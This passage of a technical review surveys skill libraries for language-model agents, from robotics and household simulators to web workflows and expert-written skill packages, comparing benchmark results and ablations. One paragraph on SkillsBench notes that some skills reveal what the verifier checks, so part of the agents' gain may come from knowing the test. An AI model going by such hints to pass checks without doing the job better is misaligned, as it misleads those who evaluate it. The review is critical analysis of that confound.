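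The agent scored 14 points lower with functions written from single demonstrations than with no functions, a clear case of negative transfer. Tziafas and Kasaei explain that the model tended to write one function per instruction, so the functions did not generalise. A model needs examples of several tasks to find what they have in common. The agent later used its functions on a real two-armed robot, but the researchers report this as a demonstration, without success rates.

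### Contracts that experience can correct

An agent can also learn through practice that a stored skill is wrong, but most of the libraries above have no way to act on this. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library that does, and tests it in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent reads what is in a room and types commands, such as cleaning an object and putting it away.

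Skill-V stores each skill as a "contract" with four parts: a description of its purpose and scope, a procedure in plain language, a rubric and a version history. The rubric lists when the skill applies and the criteria that the harness can check mechanically against a trajectory, such as whether a required action occurred. Each criterion has a weight. An attempt passes if it meets criteria worth at least 70% of the total weight across all the skills that apply, and breaks none of the criteria marked as hard.

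The harness compares this verdict with what happened in the simulation. The rubric is probably too loose if an attempt passes it but fails the task, and probably too strict if an attempt breaks it but completes the task. In either case, a separate language model proposes a correction to the skill's conditions, steps or criteria, but may not change its purpose. For example, one skill warned against repeated checking and treated any two identical actions in a row as a loop. A successful attempt contained such a pair, so the revision raised the limit to three.

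Before accepting a revision, the harness replays past trajectories to compare the new rubric with the old one. The new rubric must disagree with the real outcomes no more often, reject no larger a share of successes, and do at least as well on the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The model also writes new skills after failed tasks, and the agent can use them immediately. On ALFWorld, the library grew from 55 entries to 205, and the harness accepted ten revisions. The harness never deletes a skill, which Ma and colleagues list as a limitation.

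The agent itself runs on Qwen2.5 7B, which the researchers trained with GRPO while the library grew. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely.

### Instructions for one stage at a time

*StateSkill-Agent* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each robot skill into stages, such as reaching, grasping and placing, and loads the advice for a stage only when the robot gets there, whereas a long written skill gives the model advice about every stage at once. The skill is a finite-state machine, a set of states with rules for moving between them. Each stage has its own instructions, a "gate" that uses the latest observations to determine whether to move on, and an "action prior" that records how often each kind of action suits that stage.

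Where the model's action probabilities are available, the harness multiplies them by the prior and rescales the products to add up to one. Suppose that after a missed grasp the model gives 60% to carrying the object away and 40% to grasping again, while the prior gives 20% and 80%. The products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the chance of grasping again rises to 73%. In a published example, an agent without the skill mistook a missed grasp for a success and moved to the target without the object. With the skill, it noticed the miss, tried again and finished the task.

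GPT-5.5 writes the first skills from recorded attempts. A model then revises them using new successes and failures, and the harness keeps a revision only if it raises the success rate on a set of validation tasks. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the agent's own model, Qwen3.5 9B, with a version of GRPO. A failed attempt earns nothing, while a successful one earns one point plus a bonus for its speed in each stage relative to other successful attempts. If the others took six turns on average to grasp, an attempt that took four scores 1.5 for that stage. A separate model, which stays frozen, produces the robot's movements.

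### What a library adds to a trained model

The evaluations of the two systems cover different parts of this question. The table shows results with the final library in each case. The figures for Wei and colleagues come from LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark of 80 robot tasks with altered instructions or layouts.

| | Skill-V on ALFWorld | StateSkill-Agent on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, no library | 14.8% | 15.3% |
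| Untrained model, with library | not reported | 68.4% |
| Trained model, no library | 78.6% | not reported |
| Trained model, with library | 95.3% | 70.9% |

In Skill-V, training accounted for most of the improvement, but the library still added 16.7 points to the trained model's success rate. Ma and colleagues froze the trained model and changed only the skills it could use. It solved 78.59% of tasks without skills, 88.99% with the initial library and 95.30% with the evolved one. Training with skills doesn't seem to have inflated this gain by making the model worse without them, because the same kind of model trained with GRPO and no skills scored 77.6%, almost the same as the frozen model without skills. The similar scores also suggest that training didn't move the skills into the model's weights.

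The evolved library's gain over the initial one is less certain. The paper's settings list 64 validation tasks, and 95.3% matches 61 successes out of 64. If the score was measured on those tasks, the gain is about four tasks, which could be chance. The score also comes from a selected point in training, which tends to inflate results slightly.

In StateSkill-Agent, by contrast, skills raised success more than training did. The first version of the skills increased it from 15.3% to 63.5%, revising them brought it to 68.4%, and training the model added only 2.5 points, about one standard error with 800 attempts per version. StateSkill-Agent didn't test the trained model without skills, so it's unknown how far training could have replaced the library.

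The 15.3% is also a poor baseline, because the frozen movement model solves 50.0% of the same tasks on its own. Having an untrained Qwen direct it without skills makes it much worse. Compared with the movement model alone, the evolved skills add 18 points rather than 53. Harness VLA, a rival agent that also uses a language model to direct a movement model, scored 25.8% with Qwen. With GPT-5.5, Harness VLA scored 72.1% and StateSkill-Agent 74.0%, a gap small enough to be chance. The new kind of skill thus helped the smaller model far more than the larger one.

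The gains were smaller on real robots, where Wei and colleagues reused skills from simulation with some adaptation. Over 100 trials, Qwen's success rate rose from 60% to 76% and GPT-5.5's from 75% to 86%. Skills helped least on long, unfamiliar tasks. On RoboCasa365, another simulated benchmark, the trained Qwen with skills completed 11.3% of multi-step tasks that were absent from the movement model's training, compared with 8.5% for the movement model alone. GPT-5.5 with skills completed 16.3%, less than the 18.8% completed by PRTS, a competing system.

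### Storing skills or knowing when they apply

Results from JARVIS-1 had already suggested that good retrieval matters. Its success rate rose when the model reasoned about what it needed before searching the memory, and rose again when the search took the scene into account. Skill-V provides a more direct test. For each task, the harness finds skills with similar descriptions, checks their conditions and uses a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to reject those that clearly don't fit. That model rejected 29.6% of the candidates. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the system.

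| Version of Skill-V | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 95.3% |
| No second model to judge whether skills fit | 89.1% |
| Revisions accepted without replaying past attempts | 75.0% |
| Initial library, never changed | 73.4% |
| Skills chosen by similarity alone | 71.9% |
| New skills added, none revised | 68.8% |

When the harness chose skills by similarity alone, the agent did no better than the trained model without skills. Checking the conditions attached to each skill recovered most of the loss, and the second model recovered the rest. This suggests that much of the library's value lies in those conditions. Part of the gain also comes from having a second model read the task, which the agent trained without skills did not have.

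Adding skills without revising them produced 68.8%, again below the trained model on its own, but only three tasks in 64 separate that result from the unchanged library's. That gap is too small to conclude that adding skills does harm. The larger gaps are big enough to detect with 64 tasks, but ten revisions in a library of 205 entries seem unlikely to account for a difference of more than 20 points. The researchers report no repeated training runs, so luck in training may explain part of the difference.

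The table also seems to conflict with the frozen-model experiment, in which the initial library scored 88.99% rather than 73.4%. The most likely reason is that each version in the table trained its own model, whereas the frozen model had been trained with the complete system. If so, training with well-chosen skills makes a model better at using skills, including those in the initial library, and part of the gain from joint training comes from improving the model. Library size seems to matter less. Skill1, a rival system, scored 97.5% with 5,000 skills, only 2.2 points more than Skill-V with about 200.

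StateSkill-Agent supports the same idea less directly. Its skills are about one-fifteenth as long as Harness VLA's, and it used 0.47 million tokens against 3.62 million. Three methods that write ordinary text skills, XSkill, SkillGen and Trace2Skill, reached between 23.6% and 31.5% when Wei and colleagues ran them with the same Qwen model. But those methods' skills differ from StateSkill-Agent's in content as well as in when the model sees them. The researchers didn't test loading all of StateSkill-Agent's instructions at the start, which would show how much the timing contributes.

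## Function libraries and web workflows learned from tool use, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers built libraries for game characters and robots, and others had language models build them for ordinary software work. The first software libraries held Python functions for puzzles and maths problems, and later ones held procedures for using websites. Most papers call these code skills "tools". Programs run in seconds and researchers often know the right answer, so it is easier to measure how often agents reuse stored skills than it is in games or robotics.

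### A strong model writes functions for a weaker one

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, which was slow and expensive, write one Python function for each type of problem. The much cheaper GPT-3.5 then used that function on every later problem of the same type. One type was finding a meeting time that suits everybody. GPT-3.5 often failed at this kind of reasoning, but it could copy people's free hours into a function that works out where they overlap.

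GPT-4 writes a general function from three solved examples and tries again if the code doesn't run. It then turns three more examples into test calls. If a test fails, it can fix the call but not the function, so this step mostly checks the translation from question to inputs. The function and the worked translations then go into a prompt for GPT-3.5. When requests arrive in a stream, a third model checks whether a stored function fits each one. If none does, a strong model or a person solves the problem, and the system saves such problems until it has enough to make a new function.

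On six types of problem, GPT-3.5 using functions written by GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 using the same functions, at much lower cost. All 240 test questions of each type needed the same algorithm, such as trying every order of five objects. A single function is much less useful when the questions need different algorithms.

CRAFT, another system from 2023, therefore builds a larger library for each field. According to *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, it collects GPT-4's code solutions to sample problems and rewrites them as general functions. *Applying Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (2026) describes how CRAFT searches the library. The model guesses the name and description of the function it needs, and CRAFT compares these with the stored ones. It also compares the new problem with the problem each function came from.

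*TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) compares its system with both earlier ones. All three used GPT-4, and the figures for the older two come from the CRAFT paper. The table shows the share of correct answers, with the number of stored functions in brackets.

| System | Algebra | Word problems about tables | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs as Tool Makers | 30% | 9% | 29% |
| CRAFT | 68% (282) | 88% (181) | 45% (525) |
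| TroVE | 72% (16) | 92% (38) | 44% (8) |

### TroVE's toolbox and how seldom it was reused

TroVE starts with an empty toolbox and works through the problems in order, without seeing the correct answers. For each problem, the model writes 15 programs. Five may import functions from the toolbox, five must create a new function, and five ignore the toolbox. TroVE runs them all and accepts the most common answer, with no other check on whether it is right. Among the programs that reach that answer, it keeps the one with the fewest operations. If that program defines a new function, TroVE adds the function to the toolbox.

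Every 200 problems, TroVE deletes the functions that programs have used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times, where n is the number of problems so far. Until n passes 10,000, a function needs two uses to survive. This trimming made the libraries 74% to 90% smaller.

Using the open model CodeLlama 7B, TroVE solved 20% of 3,201 competition problems from the MATH dataset, compared with 12% for the same model writing programs without a library. Two later studies attributed this gain to something other than the library.

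Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, reran TroVE and examined what it stored. Apart from lines that import standard Python packages, the final libraries held 15 functions. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice. Three reuses in 3,201 problems can't explain a gain of eight points. The researchers then removed the option to import functions and gave its five attempts to the other two modes. Accuracy rose on three of the four subjects they tested, for example from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

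Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, found that the original baseline had probably made far fewer than 15 attempts per problem. When they gave it 15, it solved 24% of problems, compared with 22% for their reproduction of TroVE. They also corrected a mistake in TroVE's code, which had chosen a winner within each of three modes before comparing the winners. With a single vote over all 15 programs, TroVE solved 25%, but its one-point lead could be chance. Nearly all of the apparent gain from TroVE's skill library therefore came from extra attempts.

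LEGO-Prover, which stores proved lemmas for use in later proofs, had the same problem. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found only one that appeared word for word in the final proofs of two problems. They suspect that a library can add little in competition maths because the questions vary so much and Python's standard packages already cover what they share. TroVE's functions did help people check its programs. Six people judging answers to questions about tables took 17.5 seconds per program instead of 25.5 and were right 87% of the time instead of 77%.

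### How ReGAL turns old programs into shared functions

TroVE's model is given one problem at a time, so it has to predict which functions will be useful later. *ReGAL* (Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal, 2024) instead starts with programs that already work and looks for what they have in common. It refactors them in five steps, reorganising the code without changing what it does.

1. The system groups about 200 solved tasks by the similarity of their descriptions and sorts the groups so that the ones with the shortest descriptions come first.
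2. GPT-3.5 reads a group of programs together, writes helper functions for the parts they share and rewrites the programs to call them.
3. The system runs each rewritten program and compares its output with the original's. If they differ, GPT-3.5 sees the error and tries once more. Only helpers from programs that pass go into the library.
4. At intervals, GPT-3.5 edits helpers that fail in some programs. The system accepts an edit if the helper then works in more of them.
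5. The system deletes helpers with a poor record. A helper gains a point for each working program that uses it and loses 1/k points for each failing program that uses k helpers, since any of the k may be at fault.

Suppose a helper appears in three working programs and four failing ones. If each failing program uses two helpers, the score is 3 − 4 × ½ = 1 and the helper stays. If the helper is the only one in each failing program, the score is 3 − 4 = −1 and the system deletes it.

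One of the test sets, LOGO, consists of drawings made by moving a pen. ReGAL learned a function called draw_small_9gon, which draws a small nine-sided shape. A simplified example shows what it saves:

```
two earlier programs, each written out in full:
    one shape:
        repeat 9 times: forward 2, left 40
    three shapes in a row:
        repeat 3 times:
            repeat 9 times: forward 2, left 40
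            lift pen, forward 8, lower pen

the shared function:
    draw_small_9gon:
        repeat 9 times: forward 2, left 40

a later task, five shapes around a point:
    repeat 5 times: draw_small_9gon, left 72
```

Without the function, the model has to work out both angles and nest one loop inside the other. In one published case, CodeLlama 13B got the angle of a nine-sided shape wrong although it had produced such shapes before, while the version with the function drew it correctly.

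The researchers compared ReGAL with an agent that retrieved ten of the original programs as examples. ReGAL also received ten examples, some rewritten to use helper functions, plus up to 20 of the functions themselves. The baseline is therefore a control that uses raw experience without the helpers.

| Test | CodeLlama 13B, old programs | CodeLlama 13B, ReGAL | GPT-3.5, old programs | GPT-3.5, ReGAL |
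|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGO drawings | 45.6% | 57.1% | 36.9% | 49.3% |
| Questions about dates | 42.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| TextCraft, a crafting game in text | 18.8% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Algebra from MATH | 14.0% | 17.6% | 43.2% | 55.4% |
| Word problems about tables | 29.1% | 27.9% | 87.4% | 89.2% |

The gains are largest where tasks repeat the same pieces, such as shapes or date calculations. CodeLlama 13B gained nothing on the table problems. Part of the improvement may come from the prompt, which asks ReGAL's agent to think about which functions apply before it writes code. Without that instruction, the agent rarely used any of them. Sesterhenn and colleagues also cite a finding that fine-tuning a model and sampling from it many times far outperforms ReGAL.

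ReGAL's success on the LOGO development tasks fell from 55.0% to 36.3% when it learned from the groups in random order. On TextCraft tasks whose target objects never appeared in training, it solved 11.4%, compared with 7.8% for the baseline. Deleting helper functions that failed on 20 new examples raised ReGAL's success to 14.9%, and a full round of learning on those examples raised it to 17.2%.

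Some later work has models write functions without keeping a library of them. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) presents SMITH, which trains a model to write functions it can call reliably, then has it write a new one for each test problem.

### Three ways to learn website skills

Tasks on websites have the repeated structure that competition maths lacks. For example, almost every task in an online shop begins with a search. The main benchmark, WebArena, has 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and its administration pages, a forum, a site for software projects and a map. A program checks whether each task succeeded. Mind2Web covers many more sites but scores each step against a reference action.

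*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, AWM, that stores skills mainly as written instructions, although each step includes an action in code. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, GPT-4 extracts routines that other tasks could use and replaces specific values with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes a product name to fill in. Each workflow has a goal and a list of steps, and each step has a description of the page, the reasoning and the action. AWM adds the workflows to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site. It relies on the model's verdict on the whole attempt and never tests the extracted workflow itself.

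In *SkillWeaver*, by Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), the agent practises on a website before it receives any tasks. A model looks at the site and proposes short exercises, such as identifying a pill by its colour and imprint. The agent attempts them, another model judges the result, and successful attempts become Python functions that operate the browser. The agent then tests each function with inputs the model has made up, and repairs it if it fails. The pill function failed at first because several buttons matched "Search", so the model rewrote it to pick out the right one. Each website gets 160 rounds of practice or testing.

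*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which learns during the tasks, as AWM does, but tests what it learns more strictly. A model turns a successful attempt into functions and rewrites the attempt to call them. ASI then deletes every ordinary action after the last function call. Otherwise, a final step that sends the known answer, such as "2", would make the replay succeed even if the functions did nothing. The agent restarts the task with the remaining steps and tries to finish it. ASI adds a function only if a model judges the task solved, the replay calls a new function, and every function call changes the page.

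| System and model | WebArena success without skills | With skills | Steps without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, GPT-4 | 15.0% | 35.5% | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| AWM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| ASI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 40.4% | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% | – | – |
| SkillWeaver, GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 14.1% | – | – |

AWM raised the success rate by 20.5 points with GPT-4 but only 3.6 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with Claude the workflows made attempts slightly longer. The GPT-4 gain would shrink to 12 points against a published agent that also saw the page's HTML and scored 23.5%. WebArena generates many of its tasks from templates, so a workflow might only help with near-copies of the task it came from. In a test with one task per template, AWM still solved 33.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% without workflows.

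In another test, AWM replaced the model that extracts workflows with a simple rule that cleaned up past attempts by removing duplicates and steps that couldn't run. This version solved 35.6% of WebArena tasks, the same as the full method, but took 0.4 more steps on average. On Mind2Web, using the model seemed to help slightly, with 45.1% of steps correct against 43.4% for the rule.

SkillWeaver's GPT-4o-mini agent used functions that GPT-4o had written, so a weaker model can benefit from a stronger one's practice. The agent still had trouble using the functions. When asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, it picked the right function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" as the search term and found nothing.

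### Code against text

AWM and ASI both directly compare the two skill formats. On Mind2Web, writing the actions in AWM's workflows as plain sentences instead of code made almost no difference. The agent chose 45.4% of steps correctly with text and 45.1% with code. It finished 3.6% and 4.8% of tasks respectively, a gap too small to interpret. When the researchers turned workflows into actions the agent could call, it got 46.4% of steps right but called those actions in only 18.5% of tasks.

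The ASI comparison also varied whether skills had passed a test, using only the shopping site.

| How the agent received skills | Success on shopping tasks |
|---|---|
| Untested text in the prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested code in the prompt | 36.4% |
| Tested text in the prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested code as callable actions | 40.1% |

The third row is for the tested functions rewritten as text. Callable code adds only 1.1 points over the same skills written as text, so testing accounts for most of the improvement. The gain from testing may be smaller than it looks, because the paper's main results give 34.8% for untested text on this site, and 32.6% is the score of the agent without skills. Code in the prompt did worse than text partly because the agent tried to call functions that weren't available as actions.

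On ordinary tasks, the main advantage of code seems to be that an agent can test it. Testing each candidate skill requires another run of the task, so Huang and colleagues dropped this step when they adapted ASI for Crafter, where agents could not replay tasks. The test also rejects many candidates. ASI's functions passed after 15.6% of tasks, while AWM added workflows after 31.4%.

Skills written as text work better than stored functions on pages that change during the task. For example, entering "New York" on a flight site often opens a list of nearby airports. A stored booking function runs its fixed sequence regardless of the list, but an agent following written steps can read the list and choose an airport.

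### Longer tasks and unfamiliar websites

Callable code helps more when a task repeats the same operations. Wang and colleagues wrote longer tasks for the WebArena sites, such as changing both the billing and shipping address after a move. They scored each attempt by the share of checkpoints it reached. Averaged over the five sites, the results were:

| | No skills | AWM's written workflows | ASI's functions |
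|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints reached | 41.3% | 59.5% | 80.2% |
| Steps | 24.5 | 20.6 | 15.0 |

ASI's gain is 39 points here, compared with 8 on the standard WebArena tasks. In the address example, the agent without skills used all 50 steps allowed, the agent with written workflows took 27, and ASI took four. This is good evidence that skills matter more on long tasks, although the researchers chose tasks with repeated parts because they expected programs to do well on them.

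They also tested the learned skills on real sites, moving from the simulated shop to Target, from the simulated forum to Reddit, and from OpenStreetMap to Google Maps. Each site had ten information-seeking tasks. ASI's success rates were 90.0% on Target, 76.7% on Reddit and 93.3% on Google Maps, compared with 80.0%, 40.0% and 63.3% without skills, and 80.0%, 56.7% and 100% with written workflows. With so few tasks, the smaller gaps are weak evidence.

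The search function worked on Target, but the product-sorting function did not, because it selected from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually recognised such functions as unsuitable and rarely tried them. When ASI could revise its skills on the new sites, its success rates did not change, but its attempts were 0.2 to 0.4 steps shorter.

AWM's workflows made individual steps more accurate on new sites but had little effect on how many tasks were finished. On Mind2Web sites outside its training data, AWM raised the share of correct steps from 30.1% to 33.9%, and in entirely new fields from 18.6% to 35.5%. Because most steps still failed, it completed only 1.6% of whole tasks on the new sites and 1.7% in the new fields, about the same as the 2.0% and 1.0% without workflows.

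SkillWeaver avoids the transfer problem by practising on each new site. On 57 tasks across four live websites, its success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. On a car site, the rate stayed at 11.1%. The functions brought the agent to the right page in four of nine tasks there, but the agent failed at the last steps, which depended on understanding what the page showed.

### Tasks built for reuse

In the benchmarks so far, agents found repeated structure only where the tasks happened to have it. *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) builds repetition into its 126 tasks. In each, the agent does the same job for three, four or five items, such as analysing the commit history of five software repositories, with three to five tool calls per item.

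The agent can save a sequence of tool calls as a function, and can list, read or run saved functions. The harness rejects functions with invalid syntax and reports runtime errors. It also rejects a function if more than half of its output fields are empty, zero or "unknown", because such a function may run without error and still return nothing useful. The table shows success without and with this library. Token figures are averages over the tasks the model solved both ways.

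| Model | Success without library | With library | Tokens without library | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 90% | 1.23 million | 0.26 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 96% | 1.36 million | 0.40 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 92% | 0.66 million | 0.30 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 93% | 94% | 0.42 million | 0.38 million |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 86% | 0.78 million | 0.48 million |
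| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 80% | 0.58 million | 0.41 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60% | 69% | 1.04 million | 0.53 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 44% | 44% | 0.51 million | 0.30 million |

With skills, success rose by about six percentage points, from 764 to 822 of 1,008 attempts, and GPT-5.2 used 79% fewer tokens. As with Voyager, the library mainly saved effort. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models gain more efficiency from skills, but their correlation of 0.53 across eight models could easily be chance. MiniMax, which solved 93% of tasks without skills, used only 11% fewer tokens with them.

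Letting saved functions call other saved functions lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79% and more than doubled its token use, to 0.60 million. In one case, a function that fetched profiles of dog breeds returned empty fields for rare breeds. This crashed the function that analysed the profiles and the one that compiled the analyses into an encyclopedia. All three functions had worked on the breeds the agent first tried. Voyager's craftWoodenPlanks had the same kind of hidden fault, and nesting spreads such faults to all the functions that depend on the faulty one.

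Results also depended on which model wrote the functions. On eight hard tasks, all four models tested succeeded every time with functions written by Claude and used 54% to 81% fewer tokens. With MiniMax's functions, token use ranged from 18% lower to 48% higher. Functions from easy tasks also helped on hard ones, where they raised Gemini's success rate from 76% to 90%.

The design of these tasks favours a library. If a task covers N items and each needs M tool calls, an agent without a library makes N × M calls. An agent with one works through the first item in M calls, saves the sequence as a function in one call, and runs it once for each remaining item, for a total of M + N calls. That is 6 calls instead of 9 for three items with three calls each, and 10 instead of 25 for five items with five calls each. For a single item, the library adds one call. Saved functions ran 3.2 to 4.8 times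 on average, about the number of items in a task, so much of the reuse probably happened within a single task.

The saved function also passes intermediate results between calls in code, which keeps them out of the model's context. An agent that wrote a script and discarded it after one run would get that saving too. In SkillCraft, the agent without a library could make only single tool calls, so the token savings combine the benefit of writing code with the benefit of keeping it for reuse.

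## Expert-written skill packages put to the test, 2025 to 2026

The libraries described so far hold skills that a model wrote or that researchers prepared for one experiment. In October 2025, Anthropic published a format that lets anyone write a skill in a text file and give it to an agent, and people have since shared millions of these skills. Researchers then began testing agents on the same tasks with and without skills. On SkillsBench, whose tasks come with carefully chosen skills, the skills raise agents' success rate by about 16 percentage points. On SWE-Skills-Bench, which tests public skills for software work, the average gain is close to zero.

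### A folder the agent opens in stages

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) defines a skill as a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary text. The folder may also hold reference documents and scripts. The harness shows this material to the model in stages, and Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation lists how many tokens each stage uses.

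| Stage | What enters the context | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Name and description of every installed skill | About 100 tokens per skill |
| A task matches a description | The rest of that SKILL.md file | Under 5,000 tokens |
| The instructions call for more | Other documents, and the output of scripts | Nothing until then |

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a PDF file. The model already has a sentence about a PDF skill in its context, so it opens that skill's SKILL.md and follows the instructions for extracting text. The file also points to a separate guide to filling in forms, which the model doesn't open. If the user had wanted a form filled in, the model would have opened the guide and run a script that lists the form's fields. Only the list, not the script, would have entered its context.

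With 50 skills installed, the descriptions take up about 5,000 tokens. With 10,000 skills they would take up about a million, so an agent with a very large collection needs a way to search it first.

GPT-4 wrote Voyager's skills from its own successful programs, whereas people write most of the newer skill packages. According to Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills*, product managers and analysts write them as well as engineers. The new skills are also mostly text. Of the 767,430 published skills that Li and colleagues downloaded, 60% consisted of a single file. Text documents made up 52% of all the files and Python scripts 7%. Voyager's critic had to approve a program before the harness stored it, but the new format doesn't require authors to test their skills. Anthropic recommends testing, and hopes that agents will eventually write, edit and evaluate skills on their own.

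Anthropic released the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation by 20 December. The same skill folder therefore works in competing harnesses, so researchers can test one skill with different agents.

### SkillsBench, February 2026

For the first version of SkillsBench, 105 contributors submitted 322 tasks, and Li and colleagues accepted 86. They ran 84, leaving out one that needed special hardware and one whose verifier timed out. Most tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with its data, one or more expert-written skills and a script that checks the result. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice them and decide to use them.

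The researchers tested seven pairs of harness and model in 7,308 runs. Each pair attempted each task five times without skills and five times with them. Five of the pairs also attempted the tasks with cold-start skills, which the model wrote before starting work.

| Harness and model | No skills | Expert-written skills | Lift (points) | Cold-start skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 31.3% | 48.7% | +17.4 | – |
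| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 22.0% | 45.3% | +23.3 | 21.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 30.6% | 44.7% | +14.1 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 30.6% | 44.5% | +13.9 | 32.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 27.6% | 41.2% | +13.6 | – |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3% | 31.8% | +14.5 | 15.2% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 27.7% | +16.7 | 11.0% |
| Average | 24.3% | 40.6% | +16.2 | 21.0% |

Every pair did better with expert-written skills. Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, did better with skills than the much larger Opus 4.5 did without them.

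Gains by field ranged from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 points in healthcare, where success rose from 34.2% to 86.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn a lot about programming in training and much less about specialised procedures such as reconciling clinical data. That is plausible, but the healthcare figure comes from only two tasks, one on units in laboratory data and one on proteins in cancer cells, and the manufacturing figure of 41.9 points comes from three.

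The success rate was lower with skills on 16 of the 84 tasks. The largest drop, 39.3 points on a task about merging category trees, is too big to be chance. The fourth largest was 11.4 points, or about four runs out of 35, which could easily be chance. So skills probably did harm on well under 16 tasks.

### The corrected version, June 2026

Version 1.1 came out in June 2026. The announcement, which onusoz (2026) reposted, describes it as "audited end to end and verified error-free". Li and colleagues ran 18 pairs of harness and model on each of its 87 tasks, three times with skills and three times without, for 9,396 runs in total. Expert-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.6 points, from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1.

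The average lift is almost the same as in February, but the two figures come from different models and partly different tasks. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compares version 1.1 with an earlier set of 86 tasks and finds 79 in common, some with changed instructions, skills or software, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The two healthcare tasks have been moved to natural science, which has 14 tasks and the largest lift, 28.8 points. The lift for software engineering has risen to 11.6 points, and mathematics has the smallest lift, 9.7 points.

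The ten tasks where skills helped most account for 7.7 of the 16.6 points of average gain. Success rose by an average of 67 points on those ten and about ten points on the other 77. In one of the ten, the agent must find the river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, agents tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill identifies the Log-Pearson Type III distribution as the US Geological Survey's method and names the functions that compute it. With the skill, agents succeeded 68.5% of the time.

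Li and colleagues also looked for common features in the skills behind the ten largest gains. Several supplied a tested script or named the right data source. One stated the exact file format that the verifier checks, and others stated a property of the answer that it tests. A specialist would know many such conventions, so they are legitimate to include in a skill. But they also tell the agent what will be tested, and part of the gain may come from that rather than from doing the job better.

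Skills lowered success on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. Each task was run 54 times in each condition, so the largest loss amounts to four runs and the smallest to one. Even so, when the researchers read the records of these tasks, they found three ways that skills hindered the agent. Some skills pointed it to a heavy optimisation method where a simple one would do, some replaced a better approach it already had, and others required software it could not debug. The researchers recommend that skill authors state when a skill doesn't apply and include a simpler fallback.

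These skills mainly raised success, whereas Voyager's library and the saved functions in SkillCraft mainly saved effort. Token use was about 20% higher with skills on average across the 18 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 used 38% fewer tokens in the OpenHands harness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than twice as many. Running time stayed about the same overall.

### How many skills, and how long

Both versions of the paper recommend a few focused skills over many, based on the following comparison.

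| Skills supplied with the task | Lift, February | Lift, June | Tasks, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +17.8 | +18.0 | 23 |
| Two or three | +18.6 | +19.0 | 43 |
| Four or more | +5.9 | +10.1 | 21 |

The researchers suggest that too many skills overload the agent or give it conflicting advice. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't test it, because each row contains different tasks. A contributor who attached five skills to a task probably did so because the task combined five kinds of work, and the agent may fail such a task for reasons that no skill addresses. In the June version, agents without skills did about equally well on all three groups, so the tasks with many skills weren't simply harder, but skills might still help more on some groups than on others. Lifts on single tasks ranged from −7 to +93 points, so a nine-point gap between groups of 43 and 21 tasks could be due to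 chance. A controlled test would run the same task with one, three and five of its skills, or add skills it doesn't need.

The evidence on the length of skills has the same weakness. The longest documents helped least in both versions, with a lift of −2.9 points in February and +0.7 in June, but only five tasks in the June version had documents that long. "Standard" documents did clearly worse than both shorter and more detailed ones in February, but did best in June. Very long skills may well be a bad idea, but an author can't tell from these figures whether to write one page or three.

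### Whether stronger models gain less

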